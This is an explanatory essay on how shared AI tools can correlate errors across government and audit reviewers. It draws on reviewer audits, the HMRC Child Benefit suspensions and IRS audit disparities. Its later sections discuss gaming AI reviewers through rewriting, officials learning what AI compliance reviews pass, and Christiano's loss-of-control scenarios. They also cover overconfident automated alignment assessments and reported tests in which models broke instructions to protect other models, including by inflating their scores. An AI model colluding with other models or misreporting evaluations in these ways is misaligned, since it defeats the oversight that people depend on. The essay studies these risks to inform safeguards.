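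The best evidence for useful differences between AI reviewers comes from a test on scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewing systems. The errors included altered equations, inconsistent numbers and false descriptions of cited papers. For the 177 astrophysics errors, they compared which ones six kinds of reviewer caught. The correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so the reviewers tended to catch the same errors, but not always.

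Two of the best systems often caught different errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, caught 71% of the astrophysics errors, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code caught 61% when it had detailed instructions. The correlation between their detections was 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 for errors in numbers and for errors in citations. There were only 45 errors of each of those types, so the 0.04 could be off by almost 0.3 in either direction, but it is still much lower than the correlations in Kohli's panel.

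These two systems differ mainly in how they work. Skepthical uses models from three companies, including the Claude model that runs Claude Code. But Skepthical must retrieve the cited papers and run a set of checks, while Claude Code chooses what to check and often writes short programs to do so. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers, but it never did. The most similar pair in the comparison was a hosted reviewer from Stanford and a group of ordinary language models that only read the paper and wrote a report.

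Even with a low correlation, the pair would miss many errors of a kind that each tool often misses. Skepthical missed 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code missed 73%, so at a correlation of 0.04, about 40% would get past both. They missed 20% and 9% of the errors in numbers, so only about 2% of those would get past both. Accuracy also varied between suppliers. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. An agency that chose the weakest of these for variety would gain few additional findings.

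A smaller change of method can also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which models turned programming tasks into formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. On one set of tasks, when two specifications were both incorrect, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 22% if they were in different ones. On another set, using different languages reduced the rate from 10% to 6%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends combining AI judges with rule-based checks and human review.

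### Several advisers on one screen

An agency could show every reader the answers from all the tools instead of giving different readers different tools. Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people use such a panel in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They recruited 348 people online and asked them to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants first made their own prediction, then read advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

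People did better with a small panel than with one adviser, but a larger panel did not help further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the participants were not professionals. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a panel, but not how often tools from different suppliers would give them a useful dissenting answer.

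As advisers' errors become more alike, fewer advisers dissent, even when the majority is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. This happened about once in 2,000 questions with moderate dependence and about once in 66 with stronger dependence. At least two advisers took each side on 95% of questions when advisers were independent, but on only 63% with the stronger dependence.

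The simulation sets dependence at 0.2 and 0.5 on an underlying scale, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.12 and 0.32 between errors. Gorbett and colleagues' average correlation of 0.26 for different families falls within this range. At that average, all 14 simulated advisers would be wrong on about one question in 130, although an examiner who sees 14 tools agree might reasonably think a mistake almost impossible.

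### What a second supplier buys

To see what these correlations would mean for an agency, suppose the readers in the two-reader example use different tools, each of which misses 10% of the 500 violations. Each reader sees only their own tool's output and accepts 90% of its wrong all-clears, as before.

| Tools | Correlation of misses | Missed by both tools | Missed by both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
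| One shared tool | 1 | 50 | about 42 |
| As alike as Kohli's closest pair, from different suppliers | 0.60 | 32 | 28 |
| Average pair from one family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 21 | 19 |
| Average pair from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 17 | 16 |
| Different methods, as on numbers and citations (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 0.04 | 7 | 8 |
| Unrelated tools | 0 | 5 | 6 |
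| No tools | | | 20 |

The correlations come from different tasks, so the table is only a rough guide to what an inspectorate would find. It suggests that a second tool is well worth having, and that most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even one from the same family. Replacing one shared tool with two models from the same family would catch about 23 more violations, and choosing the second from another family would add only a few to that. Two nearly identical models would add far fewer than 23. With an unlucky choice of suppliers, the agency would still miss more violations than it did without any tools.

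The range in the table is a reason for the agency to test tools in pairs on known violations. Two tools with excellent individual scores may be a poor combination if they fail on the same cases, and knowing who made them is little help in predicting this.

A second supplier also offers some protection against drift. If half the FDA's reviewers had been using another company's model when Elsa moved from Claude to Gemini, a change in how often the two groups disagreed could have shown that something had shifted, though not which group was right.

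Using different suppliers doesn't help when the fault is in what the agency gives both tools. If its search system fails to retrieve an inspection report, neither a Claude model nor a Gemini model will have it. A mistake in the instructions also reaches both tools. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs all came from one specification, and an error in it could have passed into every version.

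## Would appeals, outcome data and quality checks notice a uniform error?

If an agency's tools and readers all make the same mistake, someone else has to notice it. The people the agency examines can appeal. Its analysts can compare the tool's ratings with what inspectors later found, and its quality unit can recheck a sample of finished files. A uniform error sometimes comes to light sooner than scattered human errors would, depending on who it harms and what evidence the checkers use. Defenders of common tools expect earlier detection because a uniform error affects so many cases at once.

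### Appeals find false accusations

Firms appeal when they are wrongly accused but not when they are wrongly cleared, so responding to appeals can lead an agency to miss more violations. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 clean files and wrongly clears 50 violations, and 30 of the wrongly accused firms appeal. The agency hears about 30 mistakes, all from the tool being too strict. If it responds by making the tool more lenient, the tool will probably also clear more violations, without prompting any appeals.

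Child Benefit in the UK has been both wrongly paid and wrongly stopped. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. Parents must normally live in the UK and are supposed to tell HMRC if they move abroad. But HMRC may approve a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Payments to families who had left could therefore continue for years. When HMRC began stopping payments to families who had not left, the mistake became public in less than three months.

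### The Child Benefit suspensions

HMRC identified these families by matching its list of claimants against Home Office travel records, without using a model trained on past cases. It told the auditors that it did not automate its decisions and that staff suspended payments by hand. The case is still relevant to shared tools because staff acted on thousands of files using one source of evidence, which had the same faults in every file.

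The Home Office had warned HMRC not to rely on the travel data alone to decide where someone lived. The data came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included passengers who never boarded. HMRC used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants and got back those who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad. Experienced staff investigated 4,183 of these matches and removed 527 because payroll records showed that the claimants had evidently kept working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations, and estimated that the pilot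 had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments.

By the same figures, HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, nearly two in five, even with the payroll check. The problem was therefore visible in the pilot, but HMRC treated the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately and expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

The 61% may also have been too high at first. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and its results have no separate category for them, so it seems to have counted them as ineligible. About 14% of the claimants it judged ineligible in the pilot later won on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

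When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff it had planned to use were unavailable, so it brought in temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. As a result, payments stopped before anyone had looked at the main evidence that did not come from the travel data. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

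The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother whose case involved several of these faults. She had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but was too ill to go. Two years later, HMRC told her in writing that it had information she had left the country, and stopped her benefit. A 12-month search would not have reached back to that trip. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, so a payroll check would probably have cleared her. The article also describes a self-employed lecturer who lost her benefit over a postponed trip to Mexico. The payroll check would not have helped her, because payroll records leave out self-employed people.

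Northern Ireland had a separate problem, because people who flew out from there and came home through Ireland crossed a land border where nobody recorded their return. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, and the wider failure first came to light there.

### How the suspensions came to light

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September 2025, then several thousand a week. It received 141 calls from affected claimants in the week beginning 8 September and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act, as calls increased and the press and members of Parliament raised concerns.

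Reporters give themselves more of the credit. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* says that HMRC changed nothing until The Detail and the Guardian published their findings. Earlier, when the problem still seemed confined to Northern Ireland, HMRC's press office told The Detail that it had identified no wider issues.

HMRC's indicators were of little use. It measured how many claims it found ineligible and how much money it saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were treated. It counted complaints only for Child Benefit as a whole, and that number did not rise. Even after mid-October, HMRC took time to stop opening enquiries. It opened 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

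HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler payroll check on the cases already open and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised and let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. A spokesperson told The Detail that HMRC was "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate".

By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants, or 59%, and judged 38% ineligible, with the rest undecided. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" wrongly suspended claimants, which appears to leave out those whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check. On these figures, if HMRC had kept the check at the start, about 5,300 of the 14,156 would have avoided suspension. HMRC would still have suspended most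 of the others, and the pilot should have led it to expect this.

Some of the 14,156 may not have been eligible. The auditors think accepting confirmation by telephone probably lowered the standard of evidence. If some families who had moved abroad kept their benefit as a result, neither they nor anyone else would have had a reason to complain.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It moved the payroll check back to the start of the process and gave claimants a month to reply before it suspended payments. It also added ferry and rail records and excluded claimants from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. The National Audit Office's report in June followed the press coverage and also drew on an internal audit, which had found that no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme.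 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then took up the case, according to the committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

The case partly supports those who defend shared tools. HMRC made the same kinds of mistake thousands of times within a few weeks, so there were enough victims for reporters to find a pattern. If caseworkers had wrongly suspended payments to a few families a week over many years, each family might have seemed an isolated case.

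### What outcome data leave out

An agency could look for errors that nobody complains about by comparing the tool's ratings with what examiners later found, but it usually knows the outcome only for the cases it examined. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Suppose inspectors follow a tool's warnings and visit only large canneries, and they find violations at half of them. The agency can then calculate how often the warnings were right, but it can't tell whether the small canneries had violations too.

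This kind of gap hid a skew in US tax audits for years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one return in 200 and does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate from about 148 million returns for 2014 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They found similar disparities in the other years they checked between 2010 and 2018.

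This case concerns how the IRS selected returns and is not evidence that examiners deferred to a tool. About 70% of the gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. An automated program that did not use race picked about three-quarters of the audited returns in that group, and no one reviewed its choices.

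The researchers were mainly academics but included IRS and Treasury staff. Data on race were missing, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they averaged the audit rates, counting a person with a 70% probability as 70% Black and 30% non-Black. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. Second, they fitted a straight line to show how the audit rate changed as the probability rose from 0 to 1. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

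The team tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

### What random audits made it possible to test

Black taxpayers might have had more audits because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because they say little about the people whom the IRS left alone. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, going through their returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. For people of race *j* who underreported an amount *k*, they calculated the audit rate as

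Pr(audited | j, k) = Pr(k | audited, j) × Pr(audited | j) / Pr(k | j).

The first term on the right comes from the results of ordinary audits, and the second is the estimated audit rate for that race. Only the last term, how common that amount of underreporting is among everyone of that race, requires random audits. The calculation showed that Black claimants of the credit had a higher audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

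Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns, keeping the total number of audits of these claimants the same. The rates below come from the first of the two methods, which gives the smaller gap.

| How the IRS chooses among claimants of the credit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
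| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reversed the gap. People who overclaim credits often claim a child who does not meet the rules, and this error was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. But the largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. According to public documents, the IRS's main program for these audits is designed to find ineligible credit claims, and the actual audit rates closely match the simulation with that target.

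The IRS could have had a practical reason for its choice, since auditing a return with substantial business income cost it about $370, compared with $23 for other returns that claimed the credit. Whether the result was an error therefore depends partly on what the IRS should have been looking for. But the skew was consistent, nobody had chosen it openly, and the usual measure of success, how often audits find something, would not have revealed it. In the simulations, 89% of the returns chosen for predicted overclaims contained underreporting, as did 90% of those chosen for predicted underreporting of any kind. The average amount underreported was $5,952 under the first rule and $10,164 under the second, but an IRS manager would have had to try the second rule to discover the difference.

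The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of these claimants by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not respond in time. As with Child Benefit, real audit results may therefore fail to distinguish a person who never understood the letter from one who broke the rules.

### Why one error lasted weeks and the other years

HMRC paused its Child Benefit suspensions about three months after the rollout began. The people harmed by that error could tell at once that the agency was wrong, since a mother who has never moved abroad knows this without statistics. The other errors lasted much longer. The disparity in tax audits appeared in every year that Elzayn and colleagues examined over a nine-year span, and the FBI's hair examiners overstated their evidence for more than two decades.

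A Black taxpayer who received an audit letter had no such certainty, because the IRS might well have been right about that return. An appeal could at most have corrected that one audit. To see the skew, someone had to compare millions of returns and find a substitute for the missing data on race. Another researcher, Bloomquist, had found a hint of it in 2019, when he noted that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black, but measuring the gap among individuals required access to confidential tax records. People who had hidden business income and escaped an audit benefited from the skew, so they were unlikely to report it.

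The same would apply to a shared tool for examiners. If the tool wrongly reports that a certificate is missing, the firm can produce it. But if the tool makes inspectors visit one kind of firm three times as often as another, each firm knows only about its own visits.

### Retraining a tool on its users' decisions

An agency may want to improve its tool by retraining it on finished files. If examiners have deferred to the tool, those files will record its mistakes as correct answers.

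In the two-reader example, the tool wrongly clears all 50 violations in its blind class, and at least one reader catches about eight of them. The agency will then record those eight as violations and the other 42 as clean. A new tool trained on these records to give the most common answer for that kind of file will clear all 50 again. If readers come to trust it more, they will catch fewer than eight the next time, and the evidence of the error will shrink with each round of training.

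Retraining on files from before the agency adopted the tool would have the opposite effect. Without the tool, the two readers miss only two of the same 50 violations, so the records would list 48 files as violations and two as clean. An agency that discards its older files when it retrains may lose its best evidence of the tool's errors. But old files become less useful as the cases change, and they contain the examiners' own earlier mistakes.

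If the tool also decides which places to inspect, the files will contain nothing about the places it skipped. A retrained tool may then rate those places as safe because they have no recorded violations, even though nobody inspected them.

### Rechecking files with the same tool

A quality unit should be the best ordinary safeguard against missed violations, because it can choose files that the agency has cleared without waiting for a complaint. But if the unit's staff use the same tool as the examiners, the unit's results can improve while the agency's work gets worse.

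Suppose the unit rechecks 500 of the files that both readers passed each year. Without the tool, the sample contains about one missed violation on average, and a checker who finds 80% of violations will find 0.84 a year. With the shared tool, twice as many violations get past the readers, so the sample contains about 2.2. But a checker who defers to the tool as often as the readers do will find only 0.19 a year, or about one every five years. The unit would report that missed violations had fallen by more than three-quarters when they had doubled.

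A checker who has not seen the tool's output would find about 1.8 files with the error a year. A manager could easily dismiss two such files as ordinary slips. To notice the pattern, the unit would have to ask whether they were the same kind of file and then search for more.

The disagreement rate between readers is no better as a warning, because in the same example it falls as readers defer more to the tool. A manager who rewards teams for consistency will therefore also reward deference.

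Audit firms, which check companies' accounts, have used shared software for years. In 2024 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they test and monitor it. The regulator's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Where the firms monitored tools, they mostly counted how many audit teams used them, typically to manage software licences.

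The firms did test tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result, and most had well-established procedures for this. The regulator noted that firms might also sometimes consider the use of tools when they investigated what caused a problem with an audit. But such an investigation has the same weakness as appeals, because it starts with a known failure. If a tool had led several teams to overlook the same kind of false entry and nobody had discovered those entries, the firm would have had nothing to investigate.

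Most of the tools in the review were for data analysis, such as searching a company's transactions for unusual ones. Some used machine learning, but at the time the firms used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots. The review shows that large, closely regulated firms had used shared tools for years without measuring their effect on quality, but it is not evidence that the tools were causing errors.

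### Telling drift from a change in the world

Suppose an agency's cannery inspectors report 20% fewer violations after an update to their AI tool. The canneries may have improved, or the tool may have stopped recognising some violations. The agency cannot tell which from the total, and an official who has just run a hygiene campaign will be tempted to credit the campaign.

A steady total can be just as misleading. If an update lets the tool catch 50 violations it used to miss but makes it miss 50 others, the readers in the example will still find about 458 violations and disagree about 25. In a real case, HMRC did not notice at first that the Home Office was searching five years of travel instead of one, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer search introduced new mistakes, including matches for parents whose supposed absence had ended before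 the child was born.

The simplest test for drift is to run the old and new versions of a tool on the same old files. Any difference in the answers then cannot come from a change in the cases. If an update affects 1% of a certain kind of file, a random sample of 300 such files has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected file. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run each version several times to learn how much variation is normal. It should also save the old answers in case the supplier withdraws the old version.

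This test can detect a change in the tool, but not a kind of violation that the old files do not contain. To find such violations, the agency needs recent cases that someone has checked without the tool. Comparing versions also cannot reveal a kind of violation that both miss, since they will agree on every file that contains only that kind.

Someone also has to know that the tool has changed. Most of the audit firms retested a tool only after an update or other change, and the Financial Reporting Council found that they generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when it needed retesting. Two firms asked those people to confirm every year whether the tool had changed significantly. One required a new test at least every three years, even if nobody had reported a change.

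The Financial Reporting Council followed this up in March 2026 with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). According to the regulator's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), this was the first guidance on generative AI and AI agents from any audit regulator in the world. It covers several gaps in the earlier review. It suggests that firms monitor a tool's "patterns of failure", control when updates reach their auditors, and retest a tool after a change that materially affects its performance. It also warns about automation bias and says that a reviewer may need to form an independent view, for example by reading the source documents behind an AI summary.

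Most of this is optional. Firms "may" monitor or retest a tool, and they decide how much review is enough. The guidance says that less extensive review may be appropriate when a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a tool that fails only on a rare kind of case could pass the tests and then get less review on the cases where it fails. The guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that firms test unusual and varied cases, because it is hard to predict where such tools will do badly.

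## Could the skew be learned or exploited rather than accidental?

In the two-reader example, 50 violations fall into the tool's blind class by accident. The firms responsible don't know the tool will clear them and have done nothing to cause it. But a tool's findings could also be skewed because firms have learned what it passes. Or the tool might be a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, and its findings might favor its own aims.

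An agency could not tell from a single wrongly cleared file whether the skew was accidental, exploited or learned. The differences appear when it tries to fix the problem. An accidental fault remains until someone repairs the tool, and old test cases can still reveal it. Firms that profit from a fault will look for another after the repair. A misaligned AI might do well in the agency's tests and badly elsewhere, just as some diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road.

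### One target instead of 200

Suppose an agency has 200 inspectors and no tool, and a cannery finds a way to present its logs that one inspector always accepts. That inspector will be one of the cannery's two readers only 1% of the time, and the other reader will still catch a violation 80% of the time. The discovery raises the cannery's chance of getting a violation past both readers from 4% to about 4.2%. If the inspectors share a tool and the cannery finds a way to present its logs that the tool always clears, the chance is about 85%.

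*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. Human reviewers have many weaknesses, but these differ between reviewers, so fooling one doesn't teach an author how to fool the next. AI reviewers share more weaknesses, and a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

To test this, they had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with no new experiments, for about 25 cents a paper. All three AI reviewers gave the rewritten papers higher scores on average, with an overall gain of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The rewriting models came from OpenAI, but their changes also raised the scores from an Anthropic reviewer, though usually by less. Firms may therefore be able to influence two tools from different suppliers with much the same changes.

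The gain was modest, and the rewriting model had read the AI reviewer's first report, so it may have earned some of the extra points by answering criticisms. Baumann and colleagues found that most of the changes were stylistic, and that most of the more substantive ones had no basis in the experiments. But they measured the gain only with AI reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have resisted the same rewriting. People do share some weaknesses, such as the hiring managers' preference for attractive applicants.

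Human reviewers are also hard to fool partly because they are inconsistent. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, in which different reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half of the accepted papers. This inconsistency makes it difficult to tailor a paper to the reviewers, but it is unfair to honest authors. An inspectorate may adopt a common tool to remove such inconsistency, but it then loses the protection the inconsistency gave.

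Firms also learn from one another. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates what happens when regulators make rules easier for computers to apply. The simulated firms moved closer to the legal limit and copied profitable strategies from their competitors. When the regulator adapted its rules in the ordinary way, it reduced the harm but did not reliably reduce the crowding near the limit. A design meant specifically to counter gaming reduced both without extra spending on audits, although some firms continued to exploit the limit. These results depend on the behaviour the simulation assumes and do not describe a real market.

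In the two-reader example, suppose the tool catches 450 violations, and the firms behind 45 of them learn to make those violations look like the ones it clears. The blind class grows from 50 to 95, and about 80 violations get past both readers instead of 42. The tool would still catch 90% of the violations in the agency's old test cases, but its true catch rate would have fallen to 81%.

One update can close such a gap for every user, but firms may soon find another. If each new gap covers 50 violations a year, the agency misses fewer violations with the tool than without it as long as a gap is open less than about 47% of the time. How often a gap is open depends on how quickly firms find gaps and how quickly the agency notices them. Neither Baumann and colleagues' test nor the simulation measures this for a real inspectorate.

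### Officials who can predict what will pass

The people who learn what a tool passes may also work for the government that runs it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that uses AI to help review whether its own decisions comply with the law. The review passes or flags each decision. A later government inherits this system and wants to weaken the limits on its power without openly breaking the law. If the review gives consistent answers, officials can learn which doubtful decisions it will pass.

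In one version of the model, the chance that they succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − ρψ)^(MN),

where N is the number of points at which the system reviews decisions and M is the number of attempts officials can make at each. ρ is the chance that an attempt passes and could do serious damage, and ψ is the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter. Suppose ρψ is one in 1,000. With ten attempts at each of 50 points, officials have a 39% chance of succeeding somewhere. If the rules limit them to two attempts at each point, the chance falls to under 10%.

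The formula assumes the 50 points are independent. Peterson warns that a success at one may carry over to others that use the same tools, and sometimes to agencies that use a different supplier's model. If all 50 used one tool and any success carried over completely, officials would have a 39% chance of getting the same kind of decision through at every point. In an ordinary bureaucracy, they would need the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk to a reporter.

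Peterson's model separates *auditability*, which lets outsiders see what officials did, from *standardisation*, which lets insiders predict what will pass. More auditability reduces the risk, while more standardisation increases it. Reforms often bring both, so they can help at first, when they expose blatant abuses, and do harm later. Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep worse records, and instead suggests limiting how many attempts officials can make, keeping the review separate from the office that carries out the decision, and making decisions faster to challenge and reverse.

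Clearer rules might also leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit. Peterson accepts that further standardisation would not become harmful if this happened fast enough, but the model contains no data on how often it does. Peterson also expects the danger to be smaller where AI only gives advice, which is how the FDA describes Elsa. But that limit makes little difference if staff accept nearly all of a tool's advice.

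### Tools that serve the wrong goal

A tool can develop a skew without anyone trying to exploit it, because developers have to train it on something they can measure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that AI will make people much better at achieving measurable goals than at achieving what they actually want. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Christiano suggests it would eventually do this by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

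An inspectorate could make a similar mistake by training a tool to reduce successful appeals. The tool could improve its score by clearing every doubtful case, since wrongly cleared firms never appeal. Christiano expects people to recognise such problems and correct the measures at first. As the systems become more complex, people will need AI to help correct them, and they will have to train that AI on something measurable too.

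Christiano's other concern is AI systems that try to gain influence. A system with this aim could do well in training because good performance would lead people to give it more responsibility. Training might therefore fail to remove it. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often this would happen compared with training that works as intended, but considers it very plausible that such systems would appear by default.

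If these systems became more sophisticated than people, people would need other AI systems to check them, and the checkers might have the same fault. Christiano fears that society would eventually be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure". A war or natural disaster might cause a few automated systems to fail, which would put others in conditions they were not trained for and make them fail too. Systems that had cooperated to gain influence would no longer have a reason to cooperate. This would be a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they depend on. The post is an argument about the future with no experiments, and Christiano says any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

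*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose control without any AI systems coordinating to seize power. Voters and consumers have some control over institutions, which also depend on people to do their work. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less need to respond to people. The paper also describes a state whose decisions become too complicated for people to follow, so officials need still more AI to review them, and oversight boards continue to exist but no longer control anything.

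Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. It leaves out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which would slow or stop the decline. The Child Benefit case supports this objection, since public pressure helped to stop the suspensions. The objection is less convincing for missed violations, because the firms that benefit from them have no reason to fight back.

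### When examiners check an AI system

Shared deference bears more directly on loss of control when examiners are deciding whether an AI model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on this question. People or agents would combine the results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be far too confident even if none of the research agents has such a goal.

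They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose each paper has a one in five chance of wrongly finding an unsafe model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a one in 20 chance of being false, and a false assumption would make every paper wrong, that chance is at least one in 20, however many papers share the assumption.

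Errors could be correlated because the agents share their training, human reviewers share biases, or the research uses the same methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, which Kish's formula would miss because it uses only the correlations between pairs. They also expect training on human approval to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Dung and Mai raise the same problem of correlation for layered protections against unsafe AI, which work well only if the layers don't tend to fail together.

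In most fields, later experiments expose such errors, but here a false assurance could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. This is the best-supported route from shared deference to loss of control, because it requires only ordinary mistakes from the examiners' AI tools. Experiments have shown that AI models share errors and that people can overestimate how much evidence agreement between models provides. It remains conjecture that these errors would let a dangerous model through and that people could not then stop it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

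A tool that deliberately favored its own aims would be a different problem. The nearest laboratory evidence is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), every model tested sometimes broke its instructions in order to protect another model, including by inflating that model's scores. These tests were artificial and have little bearing on food inspection, where no model's survival depends on the result. They are more relevant to a company that asks one AI to help decide whether another is fit to use.

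Several AI reviewers would need similar aims, as well as similar blind spots, to skew their findings in the same direction on purpose. One reason to expect this similarity is that training a leading model costs far more than running copies of it, so most organisations will use an existing model. Competitors may also copy the methods that produced it, and companies may use each model to help build the next. If one model were misaligned, the rest might be too, in which case none would expose the others.

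The evidence that models make similar mistakes does not show that they would have the same hidden aims. Organisations adapt the same model to different jobs, which could change its aims, and models with similar training could still develop different aims. A misaligned model might also be bad at deception and reveal its aims early, giving developers a chance to correct its successors.

### Whether one model is easier to secure

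There is no publicly known case of a misaligned model skewing an inspectorate's findings. Faulty data, a poor choice of target and bad professional habits are enough to explain what happened at HMRC, the IRS and the FBI. An agency that finds a consistent error should therefore look for an ordinary cause first. The lack of known cases would be more reassuring if institutions routinely measured how shared tools affect their work, but the large UK audit firms did not.

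One advantage of a common tool is that an agency has only one model to test and, if necessary, replace. If Claude had contained a hidden fault, the FDA's switch to Gemini would have removed it for every user of Elsa. But someone has to discover the fault first, and a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way during testing as in ordinary work. The replacement must also be free of the fault, which is less likely if its developers trained it on the agency's recent files.

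Using several models gives an agency more to secure. Suppose each supplier's model has a 2% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. With two suppliers, if the faults are independent, the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to about 4%, and the chance that both are faulty is 0.04%. If the suppliers tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that both are faulty could be as high as 2%.

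How much one faulty model matters depends on what it can do. If each reader in the two-reader example uses a different tool and only one tool wrongly clears a violation, both readers will miss it about 1.8% of the time, compared with 85% when they share the faulty tool. A second model is therefore good protection for checking files, even though it could also go wrong. But if each model can read the agency's confidential records or act without a person's approval, one faulty model may be enough to do serious harm, and adding suppliers increases that risk.

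## Keeping some review away from the tool

An agency can also get a second opinion from its own examiners if some of them work without the tool. In the two-reader example, about 42 violations escape detection when both readers see the tool's output, 20 when neither does, and only about 11 when just one does. The reader with the tool finds nearly everything the tool can detect, and the reader without it looks carefully for violations in the blind class.

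The figure of 11 holds only if an unaided reader finds blind-class violations as easily as any others. If the violations the tool misses are also hard for people to find, the benefit is smaller.

### Judging a case before seeing the AI

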